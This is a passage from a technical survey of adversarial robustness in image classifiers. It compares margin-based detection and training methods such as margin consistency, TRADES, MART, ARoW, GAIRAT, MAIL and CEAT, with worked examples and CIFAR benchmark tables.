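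The bound can also be used to detect attacks. An attacked input that has crossed the boundary within a budget ε is still within ε of it, so its logit margin for the new answer is at most √2 · L · ε. A detector that rejects every input with a margin this small catches all such attacks, but also rejects many clean inputs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, consider numerical bounds on L too loose to be useful for standard pretrained networks, so they estimate L near each input. The guarantee then covers only inputs where the estimate is high enough. On a CIFAR-10 network with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, one of their detectors wrongly rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarially training the classifier reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

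### Why a minimum distance is not a ranking

Suppose a network's logit margin can change by at most 10 for each unit of distance in the input.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 2 | 1 |
| Guaranteed distance | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Actual distance | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Both images satisfy the bound, but image B is twice as far from the boundary despite its smaller logit margin. The margin falls almost as fast as the bound allows on the path from image A to the boundary, but much more slowly from image B. A Lipschitz constant limits only the steepest slope, so the margin can fall at different rates from different images. Ngnawé and colleagues make this point to distinguish Lipschitz continuity from the property they call margin consistency.

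### Margin consistency

A model is margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the one with the smaller input margin also has the smaller logit margin. Ngnawé and colleagues measure both margins from the predicted class.

They prove that this property is exactly what is needed to detect fragile examples, meaning those whose input margin is at most ε, from their logit margins. If the model is margin-consistent, then for any finite sample and any ε, some logit-margin threshold λ separates the fragile examples from the rest. This λ is the logit margin of the fragile example with the largest input margin. Because input margins and logit margins rank the examples in the same order, every other fragile example has a logit margin at or below λ, and every robust example has one above it.

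Conversely, if a pair is in the wrong order, no threshold can perfectly separate fragile images from the rest. With ε = 0.25, image A in the table is fragile and image B is not. Any threshold high enough to flag A, whose logit margin is 2, also flags B, whose logit margin is 1.

Real models are only partly consistent. Ngnawé and colleagues measure how consistent they are with the Kendall rank correlation, τ, which is the share of pairs of inputs that have the same order under both margins minus the share that have opposite orders. It ranges from −1 to 1. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.75 means the order is the same for 87.5% of pairs, and a τ of 0.28 means it is the same for 64%.

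To estimate the input margins, they ran the boundary-seeking attack FAB on all 10,000 test images, with no limit on how much it could change each image. They tested 19 models on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, mostly from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. τ was between 0.68 and 0.86 for all models except two on CIFAR-10, MMA and DyART.

The table gives results for these two and some of the other CIFAR-10 models. "False alarms" is the share of robust examples that the detector flags when its threshold is high enough to catch 95% of the fragile ones, with ε = 8/255.

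| Model | Kendall τ | False alarms (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 0.28 | 82.56 | 41.44 |
| DyART | 0.43 | 83.42 | 63.89 |
| MART | 0.68 | 29.76 | 39.12 |
| TRADES, ResNet-18 | 0.74 | 30.93 | 42.23 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.75 | 23.23 | 36.91 |
| Pang and colleagues | 0.78 | 14.40 | 61.04 |

Robustness and margin consistency are separate properties. The DyART model is the most robust in this table but has the second-lowest correlation, while one CIFAR-100 model with only 18.95% robust accuracy has a τ of 0.83.

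The same logit margin can also correspond to different input distances in different models. Catching 95% of the examples within 8/255 of the boundary required a threshold of 11.04 for the model from standard adversarial training but only 1.69 for Pang and colleagues' model. Using the logit margin as a detector therefore requires attacking some images first to set the threshold, though a few hundred are enough for a margin-consistent model. With 500 attacked images, Ngnawé and colleagues closely estimated robust accuracy on the full test set for most models, but not for MMA or DyART.

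The method is less useful on models without adversarial training, because almost all their examples are fragile and a detector has little to separate. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which applies the idea to pathology slides, notes the same limitation. Ngnawé and colleagues also warn that very long training may weaken the correlation. As training continues beyond zero error, the internal features of all images in a class move towards a single point, which could erase the differences that indicate their distances to the decision boundary.

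These correlations describe trained models. They support using logit margins to find fragile examples, but they don't show that raising logit margins during training would raise input margins, since scaling up the weights would raise the logit margins and preserve the ranking.

### Why MMA and DyART might be exceptions

Ngnawé and colleagues did not establish why the two models differ, but two of their experiments narrow down the possibilities. In the first, they tested whether unequal class weights in the last layer distort the logit margin by replacing it with the weight-normalised distance to the boundary in the network's feature space. In the second, they trained a small separate network to predict the input margin from the features, using 5,000 images, including 1,000 for validation, whose distances they had estimated with an attack.

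| Score | MMA: τ | MMA: false alarms (%) | DyART: τ | DyART: false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 0.28 | 82.56 | 0.43 | 83.42 |
| Distance in feature space | 0.32 | 80.57 | 0.45 | 82.44 |
| Learned score | 0.57 | 51.13 | 0.62 | 33.00 |

Unequal class weights therefore explain little of the problem. The features contain much more information about input distance than the logit margin does, but the last layer does not express that information as a simple gap between two scores.

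Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the layers before the last one scale distances by about the same factor around every image, at least in the direction of the boundary. They support this by showing that the distance in feature space between an image and its nearest adversarial example correlates with both the input margin and the logit margin. If they are right, the scaling factor may vary more from image to image in networks trained with MMA or DyART.

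Their training objectives may be one reason. Standard adversarial training minimises the loss at the same distance from every image, which may encourage similar slopes. MMA and DyART act at each image's own boundary point, where the logit margin is zero, and do not directly control the slope between that point and the image. For example, the loss on clean images could raise the logit margin to 5 both for an image 4/255 from the boundary and for one 16/255 away, even though the second is four times as far. No experiment has tested this explanation.

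The evidence also comes from only one model per method. Architecture alone is unlikely to explain the DyART result, since five other CIFAR-10 models with the same WideResNet-28-10 design have correlations between 0.73 and 0.78. The MMA model can't be checked this way because no other model in the comparison is the same size. Errors in the distance estimates could also lower a correlation. FAB's estimates agreed well with AutoAttack on average across the models, but the discrepancy could still be larger for one of them.

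### What an attack can measure

An attack gives only an upper bound on the input margin, and the Lipschitz guarantee gives a lower bound, so the true margin lies between the two. In Tsuzuku and colleagues' unregularised network, the upper bound was about 80 times the lower bound.

The error in estimated distance can depend on the logit margin itself. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* uses a one-step gradient attack to estimate distances. In networks trained well beyond their best test loss, inputs far from the boundary often had gradients so small that they rounded to zero, and the attack became much less effective. Such an attack would fail most often where the network is most confident, and so overestimate the distances of examples with large logit margins. This would make logit margin and input distance appear more closely related than they are.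 FAB is less prone to this problem because it follows the gradients of logit gaps rather than those of the cross-entropy loss.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, studied the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, they used an optimiser to search for the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class, then the shortest one orthogonal to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They compared networks with the same architecture trained with and without adversarial examples, which had a Euclidean budget of 0.5.

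Adversarial training moved the boundary much further from the images. With standard training, nearly all the images were within 0.25 of the boundary, and all were within 0.5. After adversarial training, about 72% were more than 0.5 from the nearest boundary point found, and 40% were more than 1 away. These distances are also upper bounds. In both cases, the distance grew only slowly from one direction to the next, so an image close to the boundary in one direction was usually close in many others.

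Adversarial training also flattened the boundary, and Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture did. A flatter boundary makes first-order distance estimates more plausible and may help explain why logit margins are informative in adversarially trained models. But it does not ensure that the logit margin rises at the same rate around every image. Paiton and colleagues did not measure margin consistency or include MMA or DyART in their comparison.

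### Penalising the slope

If the logit margin is an unreliable target because its scale is arbitrary, training can control the scale as well. Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, do this by penalising steep logits. In a network made of piecewise-linear units, each logit z_j is a linear function of the input in the region around x, with its gradient w_j as the weight vector. Their effective margin is the first-order distance estimate from the previous section, taken to the nearest rival class under the Euclidean norm. Effective margin regularisation (EMR) leaves the numerator of that estimate, the logit gap, to the cross-entropy loss and trains the denominator, the slope:

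loss = −log p_y + λ Σ_j ‖w_j‖².

In the linear example, doubling the weights lowers the cross-entropy but raises the squared length from 25 to 100, so scaling up the logits increases the penalty. This penalty acts on the slope at each training image, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises all the network's parameters.

Computing w_j for every class takes one gradient per class. For large networks, Liu and Chan instead take the gradient of a single weighted average of the logits and penalise its squared length. The weights come from a softmax and are treated as constants in the update. This saves computation but can miss steep slopes. If two classes have the gradients (3, 4) and (−3, −4), the full penalty is 50. The approximate penalty is 16 when the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and zero when the prediction is least certain, with both weights at 0.5, because the gradients cancel. Liu and Chan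 nevertheless report comparable results for the two versions on small networks.

Without adversarial training, EMR improved robustness, but by less than adversarial training did. On a small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under ten steps of PGD was at most 4.19% with weight decay alone and 16.37% with EMR, compared with 32.58% for adversarial training. On handwritten digits, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the corresponding figures under 20 steps were 48.41%, 87.56% and 92.62%.

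The digit experiments also show that a network can have a large average margin and still classify poorly. The network with the largest average effective margin on the test set, 3.21, had a natural accuracy of only 17.83%. Adversarial training produced average margins of about 2.3 and far better results on both natural and attacked images.

Combining EMR with adversarial training gave smaller gains. Liu and Chan tested a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

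| Training | Natural (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Natural with EMR (%) | AutoAttack with EMR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.35 | 50.31 | 85.74 | 52.20 |
| TRADES | 82.95 | 52.19 | 83.03 | 52.73 |
| MART | 83.62 | 51.40 | 83.55 | 52.16 |

They also tested hypersphere embedding, which removes the scale by normalising both the features and the last layer's weights. Adding it to standard adversarial training raised accuracy under 100-step PGD by 7.5 points but accuracy under AutoAttack by only 1.6, so most of the apparent benefit was due to PGD being the weaker attack.

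The soft margin of Mousavi and colleagues removes only the scale of the last layer. Their speech experiments separate the effect of a larger margin from that of more stable features. On one speech model, adding the margin term hardly changed how far attacks moved the features on average, from 81.8% below the baseline to 82.2% below. It did increase the smaller margins, and robust accuracy rose by 4.2 points. The gain was 1.7 points when the term used only the nearest rival class instead of a smooth combination of rivals.

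This normalisation cannot correct for uneven stretching earlier in the network, which may be why it barely improved the ranking for MMA and DyART.

### Margin and smoothness in standard adversarial training and TRADES

Under the Lipschitz bound, an example becomes safer if its margin increases or if the outputs change less near it. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) proves a local version, in which the guaranteed radius depends on the ratio of the logit margin to the Lipschitz constant around the example. It also relates the Lipschitz constant to consistency penalties through Pinsker's inequality, which limits the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities to at most √(2 · KL). For a prediction that moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the sum is 0.6 and the limit is 0.67. However, the method applies its penalty under random perturbations,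 so it controls an average change in the probabilities, while the guarantee depends on the steepest change in the logits.

Two models can therefore reach similar robustness with very different margins. *Bridged adversarial training* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared standard adversarial training with TRADES on CIFAR-10. Under 50 steps of PGD, robust accuracy was 53.94% for the model from standard training and 52.98% for the TRADES model. The first model had many probability margins close to 1, but its predictions changed more under attack. The TRADES model had few margins near 1 and more stable predictions. Ranking the two by average probability margin would suggest a large difference in robustness, although their robust accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

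Kim and colleagues attribute the smaller margins to the KL penalty. With two classes, let p be the true class's probability on the clean image and p* its probability under attack. The probability margin is M = 2p − 1, and the gradient of the penalty contains the term

½ [ log(p/p\*) − log((1 − p)/(1 − p\*)) ] ∇M.

The bracket is positive whenever the attack lowers the true class's probability, so reducing the penalty through this term reduces the clean margin. The factor multiplying ∇M is 0.90 for the change from 0.9 to 0.6 but only 0.20 for a change from 0.55 to 0.45, so larger drops push the clean margin down more strongly. The full gradient also has a part that raises p\*, so the formula alone does not determine the net effect. Kim and colleagues therefore measured the whole gradient during training and found that the penalty pushed the clean margin down overall.

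Bridged adversarial training (BAT) addresses this by adding an intermediate image halfway between the clean and attacked ones. It still penalises the whole change in prediction, but replaces the single KL term with two, one from the clean prediction to the intermediate one and one from there to the attacked prediction. If the true class's probability is 0.9 on the clean image, 0.75 on the intermediate one and 0.6 on the attacked one, the penalty falls from 0.226 to 0.122, and the factor pulling down the clean margin falls from 0.90 to 0.55.

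The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, averaged over three runs. Each model faced the same budget in training and testing.

| Training | Natural, 8/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) | Natural, 16/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.65 | 50.87 | 72.43 | 24.24 |
| TRADES | 82.22 | 48.90 | 70.01 | 14.63 |
| BAT | 84.84 | 52.41 | 77.56 | 25.06 |

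BAT's advantage over TRADES is largest at the larger budget, where attacks change the predictions more and the pull on the clean margin is stronger. The intermediate image may not be the only cause, because BAT generates attacks by maximising cross-entropy, while the TRADES objective maximises KL. The advantage at 8/255 also depends on the rest of the training setup. With 500,000 additional images, BAT reached 59.54% under AutoAttack and TRADES 59.45%. When Kim and colleagues instead trained a ResNet-18 with small adversarial changes to both the network's weights and the images, TRADES was slightly ahead, with 51.05% against 50.42%.

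## Weighting examples by closeness to the boundary

TRADES multiplies its consistency penalty by the same β for every example. Several later methods calibrate the weight per example, giving more to an image near the decision boundary, or on the wrong side of it, than to one deep inside its class. They differ in how they measure closeness and in whether they apply the weight to the classification loss at the attacked input or to the consistency penalty.

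Cross-entropy already favours difficult examples. Its gradient with respect to the true class's logit has size 1 − p_y, so the gradient is 5.5 times as large for an attacked image with a true-class probability of 0.45 as for one with 0.9. In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2020) argue that this is not enough. Adversarial training has to fit a whole neighbourhood around each image, and in their experiments even networks large enough to fit every clean training image kept making errors on attacked ones. As training goes on, more images withstand the attack, and their combined loss can overwhelm that of the few that do not. They also describe a "blocking effect". Because the network trains on the highest-loss inputs an attacker can find, it learns to avoid high losses, and loss becomes a poorer guide to which examples matter.

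### MART: weighting by the clean prediction

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) began *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* by testing which training images matter most. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, and selected the 13% of training images it misclassified without an attack and an equal number it classified correctly. Then they retrained the network several times, each time treating one of the two groups differently.

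- Leaving the misclassified images unattacked lowered robust accuracy drastically, while leaving the correct ones unattacked lowered it only slightly.
- Using a weak one-step attack made almost no difference on the misclassified images but reduced robustness on the correct ones.
- Adding a KL consistency penalty helped in both groups, and helped more on the misclassified images.

The result for unattacked images counts against one of MMA's choices, since MMA trains on misclassified images without attacking them.

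MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) builds on the result for the KL penalty. Its loss is

BCE(x′) + λ · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ),

where x′ is the attacked input and λ is 5 or 6. The weight 1 − p_y(x) is a smooth replacement for a count that is 1 if the clean answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. An image with a clean true-class probability of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, and one with 0.3 gets 0.7.

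Wang, Zou and colleagues single out misclassified images because a consistency penalty duplicates the classification loss on correctly classified ones, where an attack changes the network's answer exactly when it makes that answer wrong. On a misclassified image the penalty and the loss differ, and the network may be able to keep its answer stable even if it can't yet make it correct. However, a stable wrong answer still counts as a robust error, so any benefit must come from the network's behaviour on other images, and the evidence for that benefit is experimental.

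BCE stands for "boosted cross-entropy", which adds a term for the strongest wrong class:

BCE(x′) = −log p_y(x′) − log( 1 − max over j ≠ y of p_j(x′) ).

If the true class has a probability of 0.4, the ordinary cross-entropy is 0.92, regardless of how the rest is split among the other classes. The added term is 0.43 if the most probable wrong class has a probability of 0.35, but only 0.11 if it has 0.10. With two classes, the two terms are equal, so BCE is twice the cross-entropy.

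In the two-class examples used earlier for TRADES, the KL penalty was eleven times as large for the harmless change as for the successful attack. MART's weight reduces that ratio to 2.5, so the harmless change still receives the larger penalty, but the BCE term is larger for the successful attack.

On a ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 55.57% for MART, 50.25% for TRADES and 47.55% for standard adversarial training. Removing the weight, the KL term or both from MART's loss reduced its robust accuracy considerably. Some of MART's lead depends on the attack, because two of the attacks in AutoAttack succeed against MART on many images where AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack fails.

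### ARoW: weighting by the attacked prediction

A network can be confident on a clean image and still fail under attack, and MART's weight is then small. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, base the weight on the attacked prediction instead. Their method, ARoW (anti-robust weighted regularisation), minimises

CE(x) + 2λ · (1 − p_y(x′)) · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ).

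The first term is cross-entropy on clean examples with label smoothing, which lowers the target probability of the true class slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over all the classes. Yang, Kong and Kim use label smoothing because each example's weight depends on predicted probabilities, which ordinary cross-entropy tends to leave poorly calibrated.

The weight comes from an upper bound. The robust error is at most the natural error plus the share of examples for which

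1. an attack within the budget changes the answer, and
2. the true class then has a probability below 1/2.

A boundary error always meets both conditions, because any class with more than half the probability is the network's prediction. The TRADES bound has no counterpart to condition 2, so it also counts misclassified images that the attack moves to the correct class. With two classes, the new bound equals the robust error.

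To make the bound differentiable, ARoW replaces condition 2 with 2(1 − p_y(x′)), which is never smaller than the count it replaces. It replaces condition 1 with the KL divergence, which can be smaller. Yang, Kong and Kim acknowledge that the resulting objective is therefore not an upper bound on the robust error.

Suppose the true class's probability falls from 0.95 on the clean image to 0.4 under attack. MART with λ = 5 then multiplies the KL divergence by 0.25, ARoW with λ = 3 multiplies it by 3.6, and TRADES at its usual setting multiplies it by 6. ARoW's multiplier, 6(1 − p_y(x′)), never exceeds 6, so at these settings ARoW penalises robust examples less than TRADES does, rather than fragile examples more.

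On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, ARoW reached 87.65% natural accuracy and 55.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 85.86% and 54.31% for TRADES. Without label smoothing, ARoW reached 86.83% and 55.01%, so the smoothing doesn't explain the whole difference. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack was 30.42% for ARoW and 29.07% for TRADES.

To see where the gain came from, Yang, Kong and Kim grouped the test images by the probability that a separate, adversarially trained network assigned to the true class under attack. They counted how many images in each group withstood ten steps of PGD.

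| True-class probability under attack | Robust with TRADES | Robust with ARoW | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 317 | 357 | +12.6% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 945 | 1,008 | +6.7% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 969 | 1,027 | +6.0% |
| Above 0.7 | 3,524 | 3,529 | +0.1% |

Almost all the gains are on images that were already fragile, which are the ones the weighting is meant to help. Natural accuracy on the worst class also rose, from 67.10% to 74.51%.

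Yang, Kong and Kim also tried weighting the penalty by p_y(x), the opposite of MART's weight. This is also partly justified, because boundary error counts only images that the network classifies correctly without an attack. This method beat MART by a wide margin and came close to ARoW. MART's weight may not be the only reason it did worse, because its classification loss also differs from ARoW's, but the result makes it hard to argue that a consistency penalty must concentrate on images with low clean confidence.

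### GAIRAT: counting attack steps

GAIRAT, the method of Zhang, Zhu, Niu and colleagues, measures closeness in the input space. It counts the PGD steps needed to produce an error. If κ is that count and K is the maximum number of steps, the weight is

w = ½ [ 1 + tanh( λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K) ) ].

An image that the network gets wrong without an attack has κ = 0, and one that withstands every step has κ = K. GAIRAT rescales the weights in each batch to sum to 1 and multiplies the cross-entropy at each attacked input by its weight. The weights stay equal during a burn-in period, such as the first 30 of 100 passes over the data, because the boundary is not yet informative. A very large λ also makes the weights equal, which reduces the method to standard adversarial training.

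With K = 10 and λ = −1, one of the published settings, the weights before rescaling are:

| Steps to an error (κ) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.000006 |

An image misclassified after five attack steps gets a quarter of the weight of one misclassified after four. Images still classified correctly after all ten steps have almost no influence on training.

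Such a steep curve needs an accurate measure of distance, but step counts are coarse. In the linear example with weights (3, 4), a maximum-norm budget of 0.8 and steps of 0.2, every input between 0.6 and 0.8 from the boundary takes four steps. The team approximates the distance by multiplying the step count κ by the step size. This approximation stops working once the attack reaches the edge of the budget. With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, four steps in the same direction use up the budget. An image first misclassified at the eighth step may be no further from the boundary than one first misclassified at the fourth, because PGD may have taken longer to find a successful change.

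The count also depends on the attack's path. In an example from Wang, Liu and colleagues, ordinary PGD stalled at about the 14th of 50 steps and never caused an error, so the image would receive the maximum count. A version of PGD with momentum and an adjustable step size caused an error on the same image by the 15th step. Images with the maximum count therefore include both safe ones and fragile ones on which PGD stalled, and GAIRAT gives both almost no weight.

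Wang, Liu and colleagues think this explains why GAIRAT performs poorly under other attacks. On a ResNet-18, GAIRAT raised robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 48.91% with standard adversarial training to 54.81%. Under the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which maximises the gap between the strongest wrong logit and the true class's logit, GAIRAT lowered it from 51.61% to 39.86%. The GAIRAT team also saw accuracy fall to around 40% under this attack, but they reported the same drop for standard adversarial training and attributed it to a mismatch between the training and test attacks. Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found GAIRAT vulnerable to an attack that rescales the logits, which suggests that uninformative gradients had weakened PGD.

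The evidence that GAIRAT reduces robust overfitting is also mixed. On a WideResNet-32-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD fell by 5.2 points between the best and last checkpoints with standard adversarial training and by 4.1 points with GAIRAT. Under PGD with five restarts of 40 steps each, it fell by 5.2 points with standard adversarial training and by 5.3 points with GAIRAT.

### MAIL: a sigmoid of the probability margin

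Wang, Liu and colleagues replace the step count with the probability margin m, which varies continuously. Their method, MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), uses the weight

w = sigmoid( −γ(m − b) ),

rescaled so that the average weight is 1. The slope γ sets how sharply the weight falls as the margin grows, and b is the margin at which it equals 1/2. In the main experiments, m is the margin at the attacked input. That margin doesn't depend on the route the attack took, but it does depend on where the attack ended, so it is too large if PGD gets stuck.

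MAIL-AT, the version based on standard adversarial training, uses γ = 10 and b = −0.5. A safe example with an attacked margin of 0.8 gets a weight of sigmoid(−10 × 1.3), or about 0.000002. A borderline example with a margin of 0.04 gets sigmoid(−10 × 0.54), or 0.0045, about 2,000 times as much. MAIL-TRADES uses γ = 2 and b = 0, so the same two examples get weights of 0.17 and 0.48, a ratio of less than three.

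Since ½(1 + tanh z) equals sigmoid(2z), GAIRAT and MAIL both use a sigmoid curve but apply it to different inputs. The next table applies all the rules to four two-class examples, using GAIRAT's λ = −1 and a maximum of ten attack steps.

| | Safe | Barely withstands the attack | Fails at the fourth step | Wrong without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean true-class probability | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
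| Attacked true-class probability | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| MART: 1 − p_y(x) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| ARoW: 2(1 − p_y(x′)) | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 1.80 |
| GAIRAT | 0.000006 | 0.000006 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MAIL-AT | 0.000002 | 0.0045 | 0.018 | 0.95 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

GAIRAT gives the same weight to the safe example and the one that barely withstands the attack. MAIL-AT gives them different weights, but both weights are tiny compared with that of the misclassified example.

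Every rule gives the misclassified example the largest weight, even though it is not the closest to the boundary. The weights measure how badly the network does on an example, so they rise as the example crosses the boundary and keep rising beyond it. An image with a wrong label would therefore get one of the largest weights. The GAIRAT paper notes that training could discard examples far on the wrong side of the boundary as outliers, but it does not address that case.

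The steepness of the weights may explain some of the results. Like GAIRAT, MAIL-AT gives almost no weight to examples that withstand PGD. It scored 6.3 points higher than standard adversarial training under PGD but 2.7 points lower under C&W. MAIL-TRADES, which has gentler weights, beat TRADES by 1.0 point under PGD and 0.6 under C&W. The underlying objectives also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of steepness.

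MAIL-TRADES also differs from GAIRAT's version of TRADES in weighting the KL penalty instead of the clean cross-entropy. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' tests, MAIL-TRADES was 2.0 points more robust under PGD. They credit the probability margin, but the two methods differ in the steepness of the weighting and the weighted term as well as the measure of closeness, so the tests don't isolate the margin's effect.

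#### Learning the weights

All these formulas reduce an example to a single number, and MAIL's margin involves only the strongest rival class. Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, found that attacks often push an image into some other class, and that this happens more in robust networks. Their method, BiLAW, takes the gaps between the true class's probability and every other class's probability and feeds them to a small second network, which outputs the weight. Each round of training has three steps:

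1. Make a trial update of the classifier with the current weights.
2. Measure the trial classifier's loss on attacked validation images, and adjust the second network to reduce it.
3. Compute new weights and make the real update of the classifier.

Holtz and colleagues replace the hand-chosen weighting curve with one learned during training, based on its effect on a separate validation set. This requires an extra update in every round. They report improvements on CIFAR-10 of up to 6% in natural accuracy and 5% in robust accuracy over TRADES and other reweighting methods.

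### Collaborative ensemble adversarial training

Collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT) uses other models to weight examples. Li and colleagues call its added term "calibrating distance regularization". They train an ensemble of three networks, a, b and c, and average their predicted probabilities. They attack the whole ensemble, then train each network on the attacked images with its own optimiser.

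They reason that if b is right about an image and c is wrong, a's prediction decides the outcome. Such images should lie close to the ensemble's decision boundary, so a's training should give them more weight. They first tried a hard rule that treated images differently depending on whether b and c agreed. Training was slow because the extra term switched on and off abruptly. They contradict themselves about this trial, saying first that a distance penalty on the images where b and c agreed improved robustness, and later that it did not.

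#### The loss

The final version uses a continuous measure of disagreement. Let h_b and h_c be the probabilities that b and c give to the true class. The loss for network a is

CE(x′) + λ · exp( λ |h_b(x) − h_c(x)| ) · ‖p_a(x) − y‖² + μ · exp( μ |h_b(x′) − h_c(x′)| ) · ‖p_a(x′) − p_a(x)‖².

CE(x′) is the cross-entropy of a at the attacked input. The middle term is the squared difference between a's prediction on the clean image and y, a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, multiplied by a factor that grows with the disagreement between b and c on that image. This term keeps natural accuracy from falling. The last term is the squared difference between a's clean and attacked predictions, multiplied by a factor that grows with the disagreement between b and c on the attacked image. Networks b and c are each trained in turn the same way, with the roles exchanged.

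Without the exponential factor, the last term has the same form as the adversarial logit pairing penalty as Wang, Zou and colleagues write it. The factor is new, and because it depends only on b and c, network a cannot reduce it by becoming more confident. In MART and ARoW, by contrast, the weight comes from the same network that the penalty trains.

With μ = 5, a disagreement of 0.5 gives a factor of exp(2.5), or 12.2. But μ also appears in front of the exponential, so the full multiplier is larger:

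| Disagreement between b and c | Full multiplier, μ = 1 | Full multiplier, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 61 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 742 |

Suppose there are two classes and an attack lowers a's true-class probability from 0.8 to 0.6. The squared difference is 0.08 and the cross-entropy at the attacked input is 0.51. With μ = 5, the last term adds 0.4 if b and c agree and 4.9 if they disagree by 0.5.

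μ and λ each act as both a coefficient and an exponent, which makes tuning harder to interpret. Raising μ strengthens the penalty on every example and also concentrates it on examples with disagreement. Using separate parameters for the coefficient and the exponent would show which of these effects helps.

#### Disagreement and closeness to the boundary

The factor is a poor measure of closeness to the ensemble's boundary. With two classes, the ensemble is right when the three true-class probabilities add up to more than 1.5. Closeness to the boundary therefore depends on this sum, but the factor depends on the difference between two of the probabilities.

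| h_b | h_c | Factor (μ = 5) | The ensemble is right if a's probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 12.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 12.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.90 |

If b and c both give the true class a probability of 0.5, each is on its own boundary and a's answer decides the ensemble's. The method is meant to find such examples but gives them the minimum factor. If b and c give 0.95 and 0.45, their answers differ and the factor is 12.2, but a has to be very wrong to change the result. The reasoning behind CEAT suits majority-vote ensembles better than ones that average probabilities.

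The squared term does not make up for this because, like the KL penalty in TRADES, it is zero whenever a's clean and attacked predictions are the same, even if both are 50:50. Multiplying it by a weight leaves it at zero, so only the other two terms in the loss then push a's predictions towards the correct answer.

#### Results

Li and colleagues tested ensembles of three ResNet-20s against six earlier ensemble methods, most of which try to make the members fail in different ways. FASTEN was the most robust of the six under AutoAttack, and LAFED came second.

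| Method | CIFAR-10 natural (%) | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100 natural (%) | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFED | 86.94 | 46.04 | 59.27 | 21.53 |
| FASTEN | 81.21 | 47.71 | 53.87 | 22.32 |
| CEAT, λ = 1, μ = 5 | 85.74 | 51.75 | 59.90 | 27.72 |
| CEAT, λ = 5, μ = 1 | 89.14 | 46.74 | 63.90 | 24.16 |

With μ = 5, CEAT beat FASTEN on both measures and both datasets. Its lead under AutoAttack was 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 on CIFAR-100. Swapping the two settings gave the highest natural accuracy, but CEAT then scored slightly below FASTEN under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The comparison covers only ensembles, so it doesn't show whether a single network of the same total size would do as well.

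CEAT also outperformed FASTEN with other ensembles. Li and colleagues trained one ensemble with a ResNet-20, a ResNet-26 and a ResNet-32, and another with four ResNet-20s. CEAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.8% to 53.2%, compared with 48.3% to 48.5% for FASTEN. With three networks, CEAT took only slightly longer to train than FASTEN and less time than the other methods, partly because it needs no data augmentation. Adding a fourth network increases the training time considerably.

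They also added the two weighted terms to each of the earlier methods. The following table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 before and after.

| Method | Natural, before → after (%) | AutoAttack, before → after (%) | AutoAttack gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 79.64 → 82.42 | 34.70 → 44.15 | 9.5 |
| ADP | 84.19 → 83.60 | 36.05 → 42.97 | 6.9 |
| TRS | 80.38 → 79.26 | 39.06 → 45.74 | 6.7 |
| DVERGE | 85.38 → 85.64 | 44.27 → 47.26 | 3.0 |
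| LAFED | 86.94 → 85.67 | 46.04 → 48.40 | 2.4 |
| FASTEN | 81.21 → 81.48 | 47.71 → 48.57 | 0.9 |

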